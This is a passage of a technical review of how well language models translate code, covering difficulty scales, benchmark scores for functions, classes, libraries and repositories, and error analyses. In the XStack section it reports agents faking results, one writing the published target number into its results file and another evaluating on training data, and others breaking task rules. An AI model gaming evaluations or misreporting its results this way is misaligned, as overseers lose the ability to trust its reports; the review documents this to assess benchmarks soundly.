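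Pass rates for the smaller models fall from type 1 to type 3, but some of that fall may be due to function length. A longer function has more chances to contain a library call, and one call is enough to make it type 3. Comparing functions of similar length across the four types would help separate the effect of length from that of type.

*Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (2025) counts the library calls and syntax-tree nodes in solutions to 323 programming problems in six languages. Solutions to hard problems have 3.1 to 3.9 times as many nodes as solutions to easy ones, and 2.5 to 5.7 times as many calls. Such counts are quick to compute and repeatable, but they don't show whether the code uses a construct that the target language lacks. The problems' difficulty ratings are a poor substitute because they describe how hard a problem is to solve, and an algorithm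 that is hard to devise may consist of simple loops that can be translated almost unchanged.

For a team planning a migration, it may be most useful to grade translations by how much human work they need. *Translating a Large Software from C# to C++* (2021), a report on one such project, classifies the problems that came up and discusses which ones a tool can handle without a programmer. These grades depend on the tool, so they would need updating as models improve.

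## How do models score at each level of difficulty?

Jiao and colleagues tested their four-type scale twice in 2023, first on TransCoder-test and then on G-TransEval, a benchmark they built for the purpose. The models in both tests are now old, so their scores don't show what a current model can do, but they are still the main evidence on whether the scale ranks difficulty.

### A first check on TransCoder-test

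TransCoder-test has programs of types 1 to 3 (token, syntax and library changes) but none of type 4 (algorithm changes). Jiao and colleagues had CodeBERT, CodeT5, TransCoder and TransCoder-ST translate them from Java to C++, and all four did worse on each higher type. TransCoder's computational accuracy (CA) was 14.8% lower on type 2 than on type 1, and 42.5% lower on type 3. Its BLEU score fell less, by 9.2% and 21.8%.

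These falls are presumably relative, not in percentage points, because the same researchers describe a score of 97.6 as 7.9% higher than 90.4. If so, a model that passed 80% of type 1 would pass about 68% of type 2 and 46% of type 3.

The check has two weaknesses. Only about half the programs have unit tests, so the CA figures rest on a smaller sample than the BLEU scores. The scale also came partly from studying how the same four models translated programs from this benchmark, so it was likely to pass the check.

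Jiao and colleagues also scored a baseline that does no translation at all and simply returns the Java source. On type 1 programs it reached a BLEU of about 90. A small example shows how that can happen. Here is a Java function and its C++ counterpart:

```java
boolean isEven(int n) { return n % 2 == 0; }
```

```cpp
bool isEven(int n) { return n % 2 == 0; }
```

The Java and C++ versions each have 15 tokens and differ only in the first. With the Java version as the output and the C++ version as the reference, the four n-gram precisions are 14/15, 13/14, 12/13 and 11/12, which gives a BLEU of 92.5. But a C++ compiler would reject the Java version, because standard C++ has no type called `boolean`. A type 1 BLEU in the low nineties is therefore little evidence that a model has translated the code.

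### Building G-TransEval

TransCoder-test has no type 4 programs and lacks tests for many of the others, so Jiao and colleagues built a new benchmark:

1. They collected C++ solutions from GeeksforGeeks, the 164 Python solutions in HumanEval, and 25 C# samples from Microsoft's documentation.
2. Two of them independently wrote each program in the missing languages, so that it existed in C++, C#, Java, JavaScript and Python. They discussed any differences until they agreed.
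3. They sorted the programs by type, kept 125 each of types 1, 2 and 3 and 25 of type 4, and discarded the rest.
4. They rewrote the code to follow the naming conventions in Google's style guide, mostly by hand.
5. Two of them wrote unit tests, and they checked that every reference translation passes.

The result is 400 programs and 20 translation directions, or 8,000 tasks. The programs are short: *TransLibEval* reports an average of 14.3 lines and 5.0 tests per task. With so few tests, some wrong translations probably pass.

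The type 4 scores need particular caution. There are 25 type 4 programs, and Jiao and colleagues took 25 samples from Microsoft because they were short of type 4 code, so these are probably the same programs. The samples come from a collection about LINQ, a C# feature for filtering, sorting and grouping data. If the programs are the same, a type 4 score mostly measures how well a model handles one style of collection processing. It would be weak evidence of how well the model handles changes of algorithm in general, such as replacing a loop with recursion.

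### Six models from Java to C++

The table gives CA in per cent, with one translation per program.

| Model | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 83.2 | 62.4 | 31.2 | 0 |
| CodeT5 | 90.4 | 72.8 | 48.0 | 0 |
| TransCoder | 94.4 | 69.6 | 38.4 | 0 |
| TransCoder-ST | 97.6 | 71.2 | 40.8 | 4.0 |
| StarCoderBase | 96.0 | 93.6 | 78.4 | 48.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 99.2 | 87.2 | 81.6 | 68.0 |

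The models' scores are fairly close on type 1 and further apart on the harder types. CodeT5 and gpt-3.5-turbo differ by 9 points on type 1 and 68 points on type 4.

G-TransEval is also harder than TransCoder-test at the same nominal level. On G-TransEval, TransCoder's CA falls by 26% from type 1 to type 2 and by 59% from type 1 to type 3, compared with 14.8% and 42.5% on TransCoder-test. Jiao and colleagues suggest that G-TransEval's more varied sources bring in more varied idioms and library calls.

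For the four smaller models, the scale ranks difficulty well. Jiao and colleagues' paper reports results for six directions, all into or out of Java. The two TransCoder models don't support JavaScript, which leaves 20 combinations of model and direction. In 19 of them, CA falls at each step from type 1 to type 4. The exception is TransCoder from Java to Python, which scored 57.6% on type 1 and 60.8% on type 2.

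TransCoder-ST, which was trained without human-written pairs, does better than CodeT5 on type 1, but CodeT5, which Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned on paired programs, does better on type 3. They infer that a model learns the languages themselves from back-translation on a large body of code, and learns which library calls correspond from paired programs.

The evidence for this is weak. Both results are reversed for translation from Java to Python. CodeBERT was trained on the same pairs as CodeT5, yet it scored below TransCoder-ST on type 3 in all four directions where both were tested. Something else about CodeT5 must explain at least part of its advantage.

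### The order breaks for language models

These are gpt-3.5-turbo's CA scores in all six directions:

| Direction | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 99.2 | 87.2 | 81.6 | 68.0 |
| C++ to Java | 98.4 | 88.8 | 91.2 | 68.0 |
| Java to Python | 96.0 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 72.0 |
| Python to Java | 88.8 | 84.8 | 85.6 | 64.0 |
| Java to JavaScript | 96.0 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 76.0 |
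| JavaScript to Java | 91.2 | 80.8 | 87.2 | 88.0 |

Java to C++ is the only direction in which scores follow the expected order from type 1 to type 4. From JavaScript to Java, type 2 has the lowest score, and type 4, supposedly the hardest, has the second highest, after type 1. StarCoderBase's scores follow the expected order in only two of the six directions.

Averaged over the six directions, gpt-3.5-turbo scores 94.9% on type 1, 87.7% on type 2, 88.5% on type 3 and 72.7% on type 4. CodeT5 scores 85.6%, 69.5%, 51.6% and 1.3% on the same four types. CodeT5's score falls 18 points from type 2 (syntax) to type 3 (libraries), but gpt-3.5-turbo's does not fall.

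### How precise are these scores?

A single type 4 program is worth four percentage points. From Java to C++, gpt-3.5-turbo passed 17 of 25. One standard way to get a 95% interval for the underlying pass rate is the Wilson formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of programs, and z is 1.96. With p = 0.68 and n = 25, the interval is (0.757 ± 0.198) / 1.154, or roughly 48% to 83%. The score of 22 out of 25 from JavaScript to Java has an interval of 70% to 96%, which overlaps heavily with the first. Even a score of 0 out of 25 is compatible with a true pass rate of up to 13%.

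Even with 125 programs each, types 2 and 3 have too few to settle small differences. From JavaScript to Java, gpt-3.5-turbo passed 101 type 2 programs and 109 type 3 programs. If the two types were equally hard, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six, so these results don't prove that library changes are easier than syntax changes for this model. However, gpt-3.5-turbo doesn't show the large drop seen in the smaller models.

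Type 4 is probably still harder for gpt-3.5-turbo, which scores lowest on that type in five of the six directions. But the same 25 programs appear in every direction, so these results are much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. The small models clearly do far worse on type 4. In Java to C++ translation, CodeT5 scored 60 of 125 on type 3 and 0 of 25 on type 4, and the intervals for the two scores are far apart.

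### The effect of training data

Another experiment helps explain why the types rank difficulty for some models and not for others. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5 on the full set of 8,389 paired programs, then on 1,000 and on 100:

| Training programs | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Little change | 11.0% lower | 43.3% lower | 0 throughout |
| 100 | Little change | 70.3% lower | 91.2% lower | 0 throughout |

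The falls must be relative, since CodeT5's type 3 score was never high enough to lose 91 points. For Java to C++, relative falls also convert almost exactly to whole numbers of programs. On that reading, CodeT5 passed 91 of the 125 type 2 programs with full training, 81 with 1,000 examples and 27 with 100. On type 3, it passed 60, 34 and about 5 programs respectively.

A hundred examples are enough for a model to learn that `boolean` becomes `bool`, especially if it was pre-trained on code. But it has to learn library calls more or less one by one, and a small training set leaves out many of them. Jiao and colleagues think that large language models do about equally well on types 2 and 3 because their training data is so much larger. This explanation fits the CodeT5 results well, but they did not test it by training a large language model on different amounts of data.

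If the explanation is right, the types describe what a translator has to know, and they rank difficulty only for a translator that lacks some of that knowledge. The ranking held for models fine-tuned on a few thousand programs. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the results show only that type 1 is the easiest and type 4 is probably the hardest. Separate scores for each type are still useful because they show where a model fails, but the numbers 1 to 4 should not be treated as equal steps on a scale.

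### Static and dynamic typing

The direction of translation can matter as much as the type. C++, Java and C# are statically typed: the program fixes the type of each variable before it runs, usually because the programmer writes it down. Python and JavaScript are dynamically typed and usually leave it out. These are CodeT5's scores for translations into Java:

| From | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
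| C++ | 94.4 | 83.2 | 58.4 |
| Python | 78.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |
| JavaScript | 76.8 | 62.4 | 37.6 |

The missing types explain part of this gap. If a Python function starts `def total(xs):` and adds up a list, `xs` could be an `int[]`, a `List<Integer>` or a `double[]` in Java, but the tests accept only one of these. Jiao and colleagues' prompt gave the language models the source function without a target signature (the line with the function's name and types), so a model could understand the program, guess a sensible type and still fail. Fan and colleagues show an example from JavaScript to C#, where the output used `int[]` and the tests expected `List<int>`.

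Missing signatures can't be the whole explanation. In the more than 110,000 translations covered by *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation* (2024), the prompt included the target signature and two worked examples, but the models still did well translating into Python and struggled translating out of it.

The gap persists in newer models. In 2026, Fan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on G-TransEval and found that 99.25% of its translations from C++ to Python passed, but only 76.33% from Python to C++. Both directions use the same 400 programs with the same type labels, so the mix of types cannot explain the 23-point difference.

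The gap between translating into Python and out of it depends on the benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averages 99.35% into Python and 87.08% out of it on G-TransEval, compared with 90.30% and 85.60% on TransCoder-Uni, a cleaned-up set of GeeksforGeeks programs. Fan and colleagues point out that 40% of the types in G-TransEval's function signatures are library types such as vectors, compared with 7% in TransCoder-Uni, which gives a model more chances to guess wrong.

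For recent models, "static" may be too broad a category. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averages 95.09% into Java, almost the same as its 96.04% into JavaScript, but only 84.00% into C++. Gong and colleagues report a similar pattern on their benchmark:

| Model | Java to Python | Python to Java | Python to C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-think | 98.6 | 94.5 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 96.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 99.3 | 94.1 | 83.7 |

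These models score at most about five points lower when translating Python to Java than Java to Python. Translating into C++ is harder, and GPT-4o does much worse at it than the older GPT-3.5-turbo, which is hard to explain by general ability.

### Later results

No published study appears to give G-TransEval scores for each translation type for any current frontier model. Fan and colleagues come closest, but they report only overall scores, and the three general-purpose models they tested are small or old. Averaged over all 20 translation directions, the pass rates were 93.23% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 92.86% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 87.04% for GPT-4o-mini.

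These averages show almost nothing about how models perform on type 4. Only 25 of the 400 programs are type 4, so a model could fail all 25 and still score 93.75%.

Some scores for single directions are high enough, however, to set a minimum pass rate for type 4. From C++ to Java, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 99.75% of 1,200 translations over three runs, which leaves three failures. Type 4 accounts for 75 of the 1,200, so the model passed at least 96% of that type, compared with 68% for gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023 and none for the four smaller models. From Python to C++, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 284 times. At most 75 of those failures can be of type 4, so at least 209 must come from the three supposedly easier types.

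Comparisons with the 2023 scores are only rough, because the setup also affects scores. In Jiao and colleagues' results, gpt-3.5-turbo averages 91.0% when translating from Java to C++, Python and JavaScript. Fan and colleagues' figures imply about 96.9% for a later version of the model on the same programs.

G-TransEval has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen it in training. To check, Fan and colleagues collected 50 C++ programs for problems that appeared after the models' training data ended. All three models scored 2 to 9 points lower on these than on G-TransEval. Fan and colleagues consider the effect limited, which is reasonable because each program counts for two points and the new problems differ in length and difficulty.

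*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on translation between Python and Java, with extra tests for each program. GPT-5 scored 97.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 86.0% and GPT-3.5-turbo 66.5%. This benchmark separates the models far better than G-TransEval does, but it doesn't grade translation tasks by difficulty, so it can't show which kinds of program GPT-3.5-turbo gets wrong.

Other studies grade the programming problem instead of the translation. *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* covers 116 easy, 160 medium and 47 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, in 30 directions between six languages. The five models date from 2024 or so, and the scores below are their average pass@10. The study also tried having the model summarise the program in pseudocode first and write the target code from that:

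| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten direct translations | 92.1 | 82.9 | 62.0 |
| Ten translations from pseudocode alone | 86.3 | 73.9 | 51.9 |
| Five direct, five from pseudocode plus the source program | 95.9 | 89.1 | 70.5 |

Scores fall steeply as problems get harder, even when models get ten attempts. The mixed method helps most on hard problems, which suggests that direct translation and pseudocode fail on different programs. Hard problems also have solutions several times longer, so length may account for much of the fall in scores.

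An easy problem can still be hard to translate. One C++ solution counts the binary digits of a number with `log2(n) + 1`, dropping the fraction. All five models failed to translate it directly into Rust. In the published example, the model rounded `log2(n)` up instead, which gives one digit too few when n is a power of two (3 instead of 4 for n = 8). Four of the five models translated the solution correctly when they worked from their own pseudocode.

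For frontier models, the nearest evidence comes from writing code rather than translating it. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including gpt-6-astra, on 99 LeetCode problems in seven languages, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. Twelve of the models passed more than 90% of their attempts. Even if all its failures were on hard problems, each of the twelve would have passed more than 70% of its attempts at those. Current models would probably do at least as well at translating short functions like those in G-TransEval, because the source code already contains the algorithm.

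## What changes when the unit is a class, a library-dependent program or a repository?

The four types describe what a translator has to know, but the results so far come almost entirely from short functions that work on their own. Most real code depends on other code. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ClassEval-T*, cite an earlier study in which only about 30% of methods in open-source projects were independent of the code around them. Size and context therefore form a second scale of difficulty:

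| Unit | What the translator also has to get right |
|---|---|
| Class | Fields and methods that several parts of the class share |
| Program with third-party libraries | Which library to use in the target language, and how to call it |
| Repository | Interfaces between files, build files and tests |

A program can be easy to translate on one scale and hard on the other. For example, translating each function in a repository might only require changing keywords, but hundreds of files would still have to be consistent with each other.

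### Classes

Here is a small Python class:

```python
class Account:
    def __init__(self):
        self.balance = 0

    def can_withdraw(self, amount):
        return amount <= self.balance

    def withdraw(self, amount):
        if self.can_withdraw(amount):
            self.balance -= amount
```

By convention, a Java version would name the second method `canWithdraw`. A model that translates the whole class at once can change the name in both the method's definition and the call to it. If it translates the methods separately, it may rename the method but not the call, and the class won't compile. The model also has to choose one type for `balance` that suits every method.

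ClassEval-T contains 94 Python classes, with Java and C++ versions that Xue and colleagues wrote by hand. The classes do practical jobs such as student registration, and average 67 lines and 34 tests. Eight models translated them in all six directions, using three strategies:

- Holistic: the model translates the whole class at once.
- Min-dependency: it translates the skeleton (imports, fields and constructor) and then each method separately, and sees the other parts of the class that each piece needs.
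- Standalone: it translates the same pieces without seeing those other parts.

DeepSeek-V3 was one of the three best models. These are its holistic results:

| Direction | Classes that compile (%) | Methods that pass (%) | Classes that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Python | 100.0 | 66.0 | 45.0 |
| Java to Python | 98.6 | 61.0 | 35.1 |
| Python to Java | 87.6 | 27.4 | 26.6 |
| Python to C++ | 80.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 |
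| C++ to Java | 89.4 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| Java to C++ | 78.7 | 24.5 | 20.9 |

On a cleaned-up version of TransCoder-test, all eight models passed more than 60% of functions in almost every translation direction. Their average accuracy on the methods in ClassEval-T was 51% to 79% lower, apparently depending on the model.

Some of this drop may come from the tests. From Python to Java, 88% of classes compile, but only 27% of methods pass, and nearly all of those are in classes that pass completely. The most likely explanation is that a Java test file doesn't compile if even one call uses a method name or type that doesn't match the translation, so none of its tests can run. In Python, only the test containing that call would fail. The prompt didn't give the names and types that the tests use, so some of the Java failures may be false.

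The three commercial models produced, on average, more than four times as many passing classes with the holistic strategy as with the other two. Part of this gap arose because Xue and colleagues, when reassembling the pieces, kept the imports from the skeleton but dropped any that the model had added while translating a method. Smaller models did about equally well with the holistic and min-dependency strategies when translating into C++. Their output limits were too short for about a fifth of the C++ reference translations.

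Xue and colleagues then sorted 1,243 of DeepSeek-V3's failures by cause. The table shows each kind of error as a percentage of all errors, averaged over the three strategies and both source languages:

| Kind of error | Into Python | Into Java | Into C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, including mismatched types | 2 | 34 | 41 |
| Wrong use of functions, fields or parameters | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Libraries | 8 | 16 | 10 |
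| Inconsistent or incomplete code | Under 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong behaviour | 88 | 9 | 8 |

The second row contains most of the errors that a class makes possible, such as reading a field that doesn't exist. Missing context makes some of them much more common. Calls to non-existent functions make up 18–20% of errors in translations into Java under the standalone strategy, compared with 4–7% under the holistic one.

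### Third-party libraries

A Python program that uses `numpy` can't keep calling it after being translated into Java. The translator has to find a Java library that does the same job or write the missing functions itself. Sometimes there is no equivalent library. *TransLibEval* dropped tasks that used spaCy, a language-processing library, because its developers found no Java or C++ counterpart.

The benchmark has 200 tasks in Python, Java and C++, which the engineers developed from 53 popular Python libraries. Each task is a class with one method that calls a library. The inputs and outputs are basic types such as numbers and strings, so a translation can use a different library and still pass. These are the seven models' computational accuracy (CA) scores when they translated the code directly, averaged over the two source languages:

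| Model | Into Python | Into Java | Into C++ | All six directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.8 | 30.5 | 33.8 | 39.7 |
| Qwen-Max | 63.8 | 36.0 | 18.8 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.8 | 18.3 | 12.8 | 28.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.8 | 21.8 | 12.3 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.8 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 19.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 48.5 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 17.8 |

(CodeLlama's published results from Java to Python are identical to Llama 3 8B's on every measure, so one set is probably a copying error.)

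Average accuracy on *TransLibEval* was about 31%, compared with roughly 80% on a benchmark without third-party libraries, a relative fall of 61%. From Python to Java, the fall was 83%. The benchmarks also differ in task length, which averages 41 lines in *TransLibEval* and 12 in the other.

The error analysis is better evidence that libraries are the main problem. Reviewers spent 360 hours on 4,831 failed translations by GPT-4o and found that 79.58% of the errors concerned third-party references. The table gives approximate shares of all errors, calculated from the published breakdown:

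| Error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Calls a library function that does something else | 22% |
| Keeps a function from the source program's library | 13% |
| Keeps the source program's library, such as `import numpy` in Java | 12% |
| Has the wrong argument types, argument count or return type | 12% |
| Uses a library that is invalid in the target language | 10% |
| Other errors with libraries and their functions | 10% |
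| Output that is incomplete, contradictory or not code | 11% |
| Syntax | 6% |
| Runtime and miscellaneous | 3% |

The most common mistake is calling an irrelevant function, which accounts for 55% of the errors in choosing what to call. About a quarter of all errors come from carrying over a library or function from the source program.

The share of library errors is high partly because every task in the benchmark requires a library. In ClassEval-T, where 19% of methods depend on a library, library errors make up only 8–16% of all errors.

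The study also tried five ways to help the models. In three, the model first described the program as reasoning steps, pseudocode or a summary, and then translated from that description. In the other two, it received answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow. No strategy was best for every target language. Pseudocode worked best for translation into Python, probably because it makes the model less likely to copy the source program's calls. Searching Stack Overflow by method name worked well for C++ but could mislead the model in Java. For example, a search for a web program's `handle_request` returned code for Android phones.

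### From one file to several

A repository spreads a program over many files, and a build file specifies how the compiler combines them. *ParEval-Repo* (Davis and Khillan, 2025) uses three versions of one tiny program to isolate the effect of splitting code across files. The first has all the code in one file, the second moves the main computation into a header file, and the third moves it into a second source file. The benchmark also includes three real applications of 780 to 3,039 lines.

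All the programs are in C or C++. The task is to move them to a different system for programming parallel hardware. For example, a program might move from CUDA, which is specific to NVIDIA's graphics processors, to OpenMP or Kokkos, which also support other hardware. The language stays much the same, but the program needs different library calls and a new build file.

Davis and Khillan report pass@1 and build@1, which is the probability that a single translation compiles. They calculate each score twice, once with the model's own build file and once with one they wrote by hand. Scores were consistently much lower with the model's build file. Even with the handwritten one, no combination of model and method correctly translated anything larger than the third tiny program, which has 133 lines.

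Common causes of failed builds were:

- faulty settings for CMake, a tool that generates build files
- names that a file used without declaring them
- function arguments that did not match between files

The simplest method translates one file at a time and shows the model the other files only in their original form. If the model renames `computeWithCuda()` to `computeWithOpenMP()` in one file, it doesn't see the new name when it translates another file that calls the function. A second method gave the model a summary of such changes, but usually did worse. Davis and Khillan suggest this was because it showed the model less of the repository.

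Some failures came from SWE-agent, a tool that lets a model edit files and run commands, rather than from the models. It replaced tabs with spaces, which breaks the build files called Makefiles. The models were also small or cheap ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. More recent agents run the build and fix what fails, so they rarely deliver code that doesn't compile.

### Repository benchmarks that grade different things

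Benchmarks described as repository-level set quite different tasks:

- RepoTransBench asks for whole repositories, originally from Python to Java. Models did consistently poorly on it, according to Davis and Khillan. It leaves out third-party libraries, and Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues (2026), in *ReCodeAgent*, exclude it from their evaluation because language models wrote its tests and no human validated them.
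- RustRepoTrans has 375 tasks, each of which asks for one function in Rust with the surrounding repository as context.
- CRUST-Bench has 100 C projects to translate into safe Rust. The model fills in a skeleton that already sets out the program's structure.

Even a single function can be difficult to translate when it belongs to a repository. *RepoTransAgent* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) translates functions between Java and C# in six open-source projects. It looks up similar functions and the classes that a function refers to, then repairs its translation after running the tests. At best, 55.34% of its translations compiled and 45.84% passed the tests. The pass rates of the three comparison systems ranged from 18.59% to 28.16%. Most of the translations that compiled also passed, so the main difficulty was fitting the function into the target project.

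### How the score changes the result

At repository scale, "correct" can mean that the program builds, that it passes some share of its tests, or that it passes all of them. Ibrahimzada and colleagues publish enough detail to compare these criteria on the same translations. Their system, ReCodeAgent, uses four agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One studies the source project, one plans the work, one translates the code and tests, and one runs the tests and reports failures for repair.

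They compared it with earlier systems built for particular language pairs. These are the combined results for 18 projects, translated from Go to Rust, Java to Python and Python to JavaScript:

| Score | ReCodeAgent | Earlier systems |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that compile | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Functions that are correct when checked separately | 97.8% | 66.9% |
| Tests passed | 93.1% | 27.7% |
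| Projects that pass every test | 15 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

By build rate, the systems are equally good. ReCodeAgent leads by 31 percentage points on functions and by 65 on tests.

The earlier systems pass so few tests because one mistake can block many of them. In a Java library for reading command-line options, the earlier system's Python version of a central class could not be instantiated, so only 66 of the library's 381 tests ran. Over the four Java projects, that system passed 16% of the tests, although 56% of its functions were correct. The share of tests passed is closer to what a user would experience, while the share of correct functions is a better guide to how much work remains.

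The strictest way to score a translated project is to require every test to pass, which becomes harder as projects grow. If 97.8% of functions are correct and the errors are spread evenly, a project with 50 functions has a 33% chance of containing no errors. ReCodeAgent did better than that because 30 of its 31 faulty functions were in the four Java projects.

Averaging can also hide differences. Ibrahimzada and colleagues report that 99.4% of ReCodeAgent's translations compiled, compared with 96.9% for the other systems. These figures include CRUST-Bench, where 89 of ReCodeAgent's 100 projects compiled, compared with 41 of SWE-agent's. The averages appear to give all 100 CRUST-Bench projects together the same weight as each of the 18 other projects. If every project counts equally, the rates are 91% and 50%.

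### Translated tests

A repository's unit tests call its functions directly, so the tests have to be translated too, and errors in the translated tests can make correct code fail. ReCodeAgent's translation of a Java library for handling comma-separated files failed 57 of 298 translated tests that had supposedly been validated. At least one of those 57 tests was itself wrong, because it supplied a list where the Java original supplied two separate strings. ReCodeAgent's translation passed all 298 tests when ReCodeAgent also translated the test suite.

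Faulty code can pass if its tests have been weakened. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) translated test suites from C++ to Rust. On average, the translated suites caught about as many planted bugs as the originals, but in 55% of projects they caught fewer, and in the worst case nearly 70% fewer. The three agents did similarly on most projects, so switching to another agent would probably not help much.

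### Larger repositories

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) avoids translating tests by including only command-line tools and web services. The tests run the program from outside and check its output, so the same tests work in any language. The agents never see the tests. The benchmark has 21 repositories, with 1.6 million lines of code in total, and 11,616 tests.

| Agent | Model | Repositories built (%) | Average tests passed (%) | Average time (minutes) |
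|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 48.2 | 38.5 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 43.0 | 16.4 |
| OpenCode | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.2 | 95.2 | 30.4 | 20.3 |

Building the program is no longer the obstacle it was in ParEval-Repo, so the build rate is now almost useless for judging whether a translation works. The agent software also matters, since GPT-5.2 passed 43.0% of tests in OpenCode but only 30.4% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI.

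The pass rate falls steeply with size:

| Lines in the source repository | Repositories | Average tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 7 | About 60% (implied by the other figures) |
| Over 50,000 | 11 | 15.3% |

The three smallest repositories are very easy, and one is a 14-line "hello world" service. But the drop between the other two groups is also large. The agents had four hours for each repository and averaged under 40 minutes, so lack of time can't explain most of the drop. They usually stopped on their own with much of the program still wrong or missing.

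Size may matter mainly because larger programs have more parts that depend on each other. *CodeMeepo* (2026) compares several methods on nine projects and finds that failures are more closely related to these dependencies than to size. In a file-upload library whose parts depend little on each other, the methods' scores differed by at most one test. Where modules had to be consistent with each other, asking a model for the whole translation in a single attempt worked badly.

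CodeMeepo, the system described in the paper, divides the work into milestones and checks each one before continuing. It passed 1,334 of the nine projects' 1,348 tests (99%), while ReCodeAgent passed 1,129 (84%). The largest gap was on `xcvrd`, a background program in production use, where CodeMeepo passed all 105 tests and ReCodeAgent passed 53. CodeMeepo also restored four behaviours of the source programs that no test covered.

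*CodeMeepo* and RepoMod-Bench are not directly comparable, because most of CodeMeepo's tests come from Java projects that earlier studies had used, while RepoMod-Bench hides its tests from the agents. A careful workflow can improve results, but CodeMeepo's 99% does not show that the problem with very large repositories is solved.

### New frameworks and new hardware

In *XStack*, the newest of these benchmarks, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask agents to move 20 machine-learning repositories from PyTorch on graphics processors to JAX on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. PyTorch and JAX are both Python libraries, so the language stays the same while the main library and the hardware change. Each agent gets a working repository and a machine with no machine-learning software installed.

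To pass, the new program usually has to train a model that reaches the source repository's published result, such as a certain accuracy. The agent isn't told which result counts. Two automated judges, both GPT-5.6-sol, then check that the number comes from the right experiment and that the agent didn't cheat. Finally, the trained model has to load into the original PyTorch program.

| Model | Reached the target result | Also accepted by both judges | Passed every check |
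|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 75% | 45% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 5% | 5% |

Over two rounds of grading, the judges rejected 56 of the 102 results that reached the target, so reaching it would have been a very misleading score by itself. One agent had written the published number into its results file, and another had evaluated its model on the training data. In the second round, an agent that had failed learned which experiment counted and could change only the script that starts the program. 21 of the rejected translations had not faked a result but had broken this rule by rebuilding other code.

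Cai and colleagues checked many of the rejections by hand and found them sound, but this doesn't show how many bad results the judges accepted. The scores are also imprecise because there are only 20 repositories. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5's score of 75% runs from about 53% to 89%.

Changing the library alone seems to be much easier. In an earlier test, GPT-5.5 moved 12 repositories from PyTorch to JAX without changing the hardware. Its translations passed 116 of 117 checks, and 11 of the repositories passed all of theirs. The two tests used different models and grading, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the hardware. The result is also very different from GPT-4o's difficulties with libraries in TransLibEval. GPT-5.5 was working with two well-known libraries, and it could run its code and compare it with the original.

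Checking the work also seems to have helped on XStack. Claude Opus 5 typically ran the source repository's experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before submitting the translation. On one repository, GPT-5.6-sol estimated that the full run would take a few hours and submitted its translation without doing that run. Thorough checking costs more, with Claude Opus 5 averaging $92 per repository, compared with $16 for GPT-5.6-sol and $1.90 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

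None of these repository studies tested the GPT-6 models that did so well on short programs, so the best agents could probably do better than 75% on XStack by the end of 2026.

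## What kinds of errors do language models make when they translate code?

The scores so far show how often translations fail, but fixing or preventing those failures also requires knowing which mistakes cause them. Later work builds on *Lost in Translation*, which Pan and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2024. The study tested models from 2023, and current models fail far less often, so its list of mistakes is more useful today than its success rates.

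### What the models translated

Pan and colleagues collected 1,700 pieces of code in C, C++, Go, Java and Python. Most came from benchmarks, and 37 were files from Commons CLI and Click, two open-source libraries for building command-line programs.

| Dataset | Pieces of code | Target languages | Translations per model | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet | 1,000 programs, 200 in each language | The other four | 4,000 | 82.0% |
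| AVATAR | 499 programs in Java or Python | The other four | 1,996 | 61.5% |
| EvalPlus | 164 Python functions | Java | 164 | 79.3% |
| Commons CLI | 22 Java files | Python | 22 | 13.6% |
| Click | 15 Python files | Java | 15 | 0% |

There were 31 settings, each a different combination of dataset, source language and target language. Seven models each attempted every translation once, 43,379 in all. They were GPT-4, three other general-purpose models (Llama 2, Airoboros and Vicuna) and three models for code (StarCoder, CodeGen and CodeGeeX). All but GPT-4 had 13 to 16 billion parameters. The prompt contained only the instruction, the names of the two languages and the source code.

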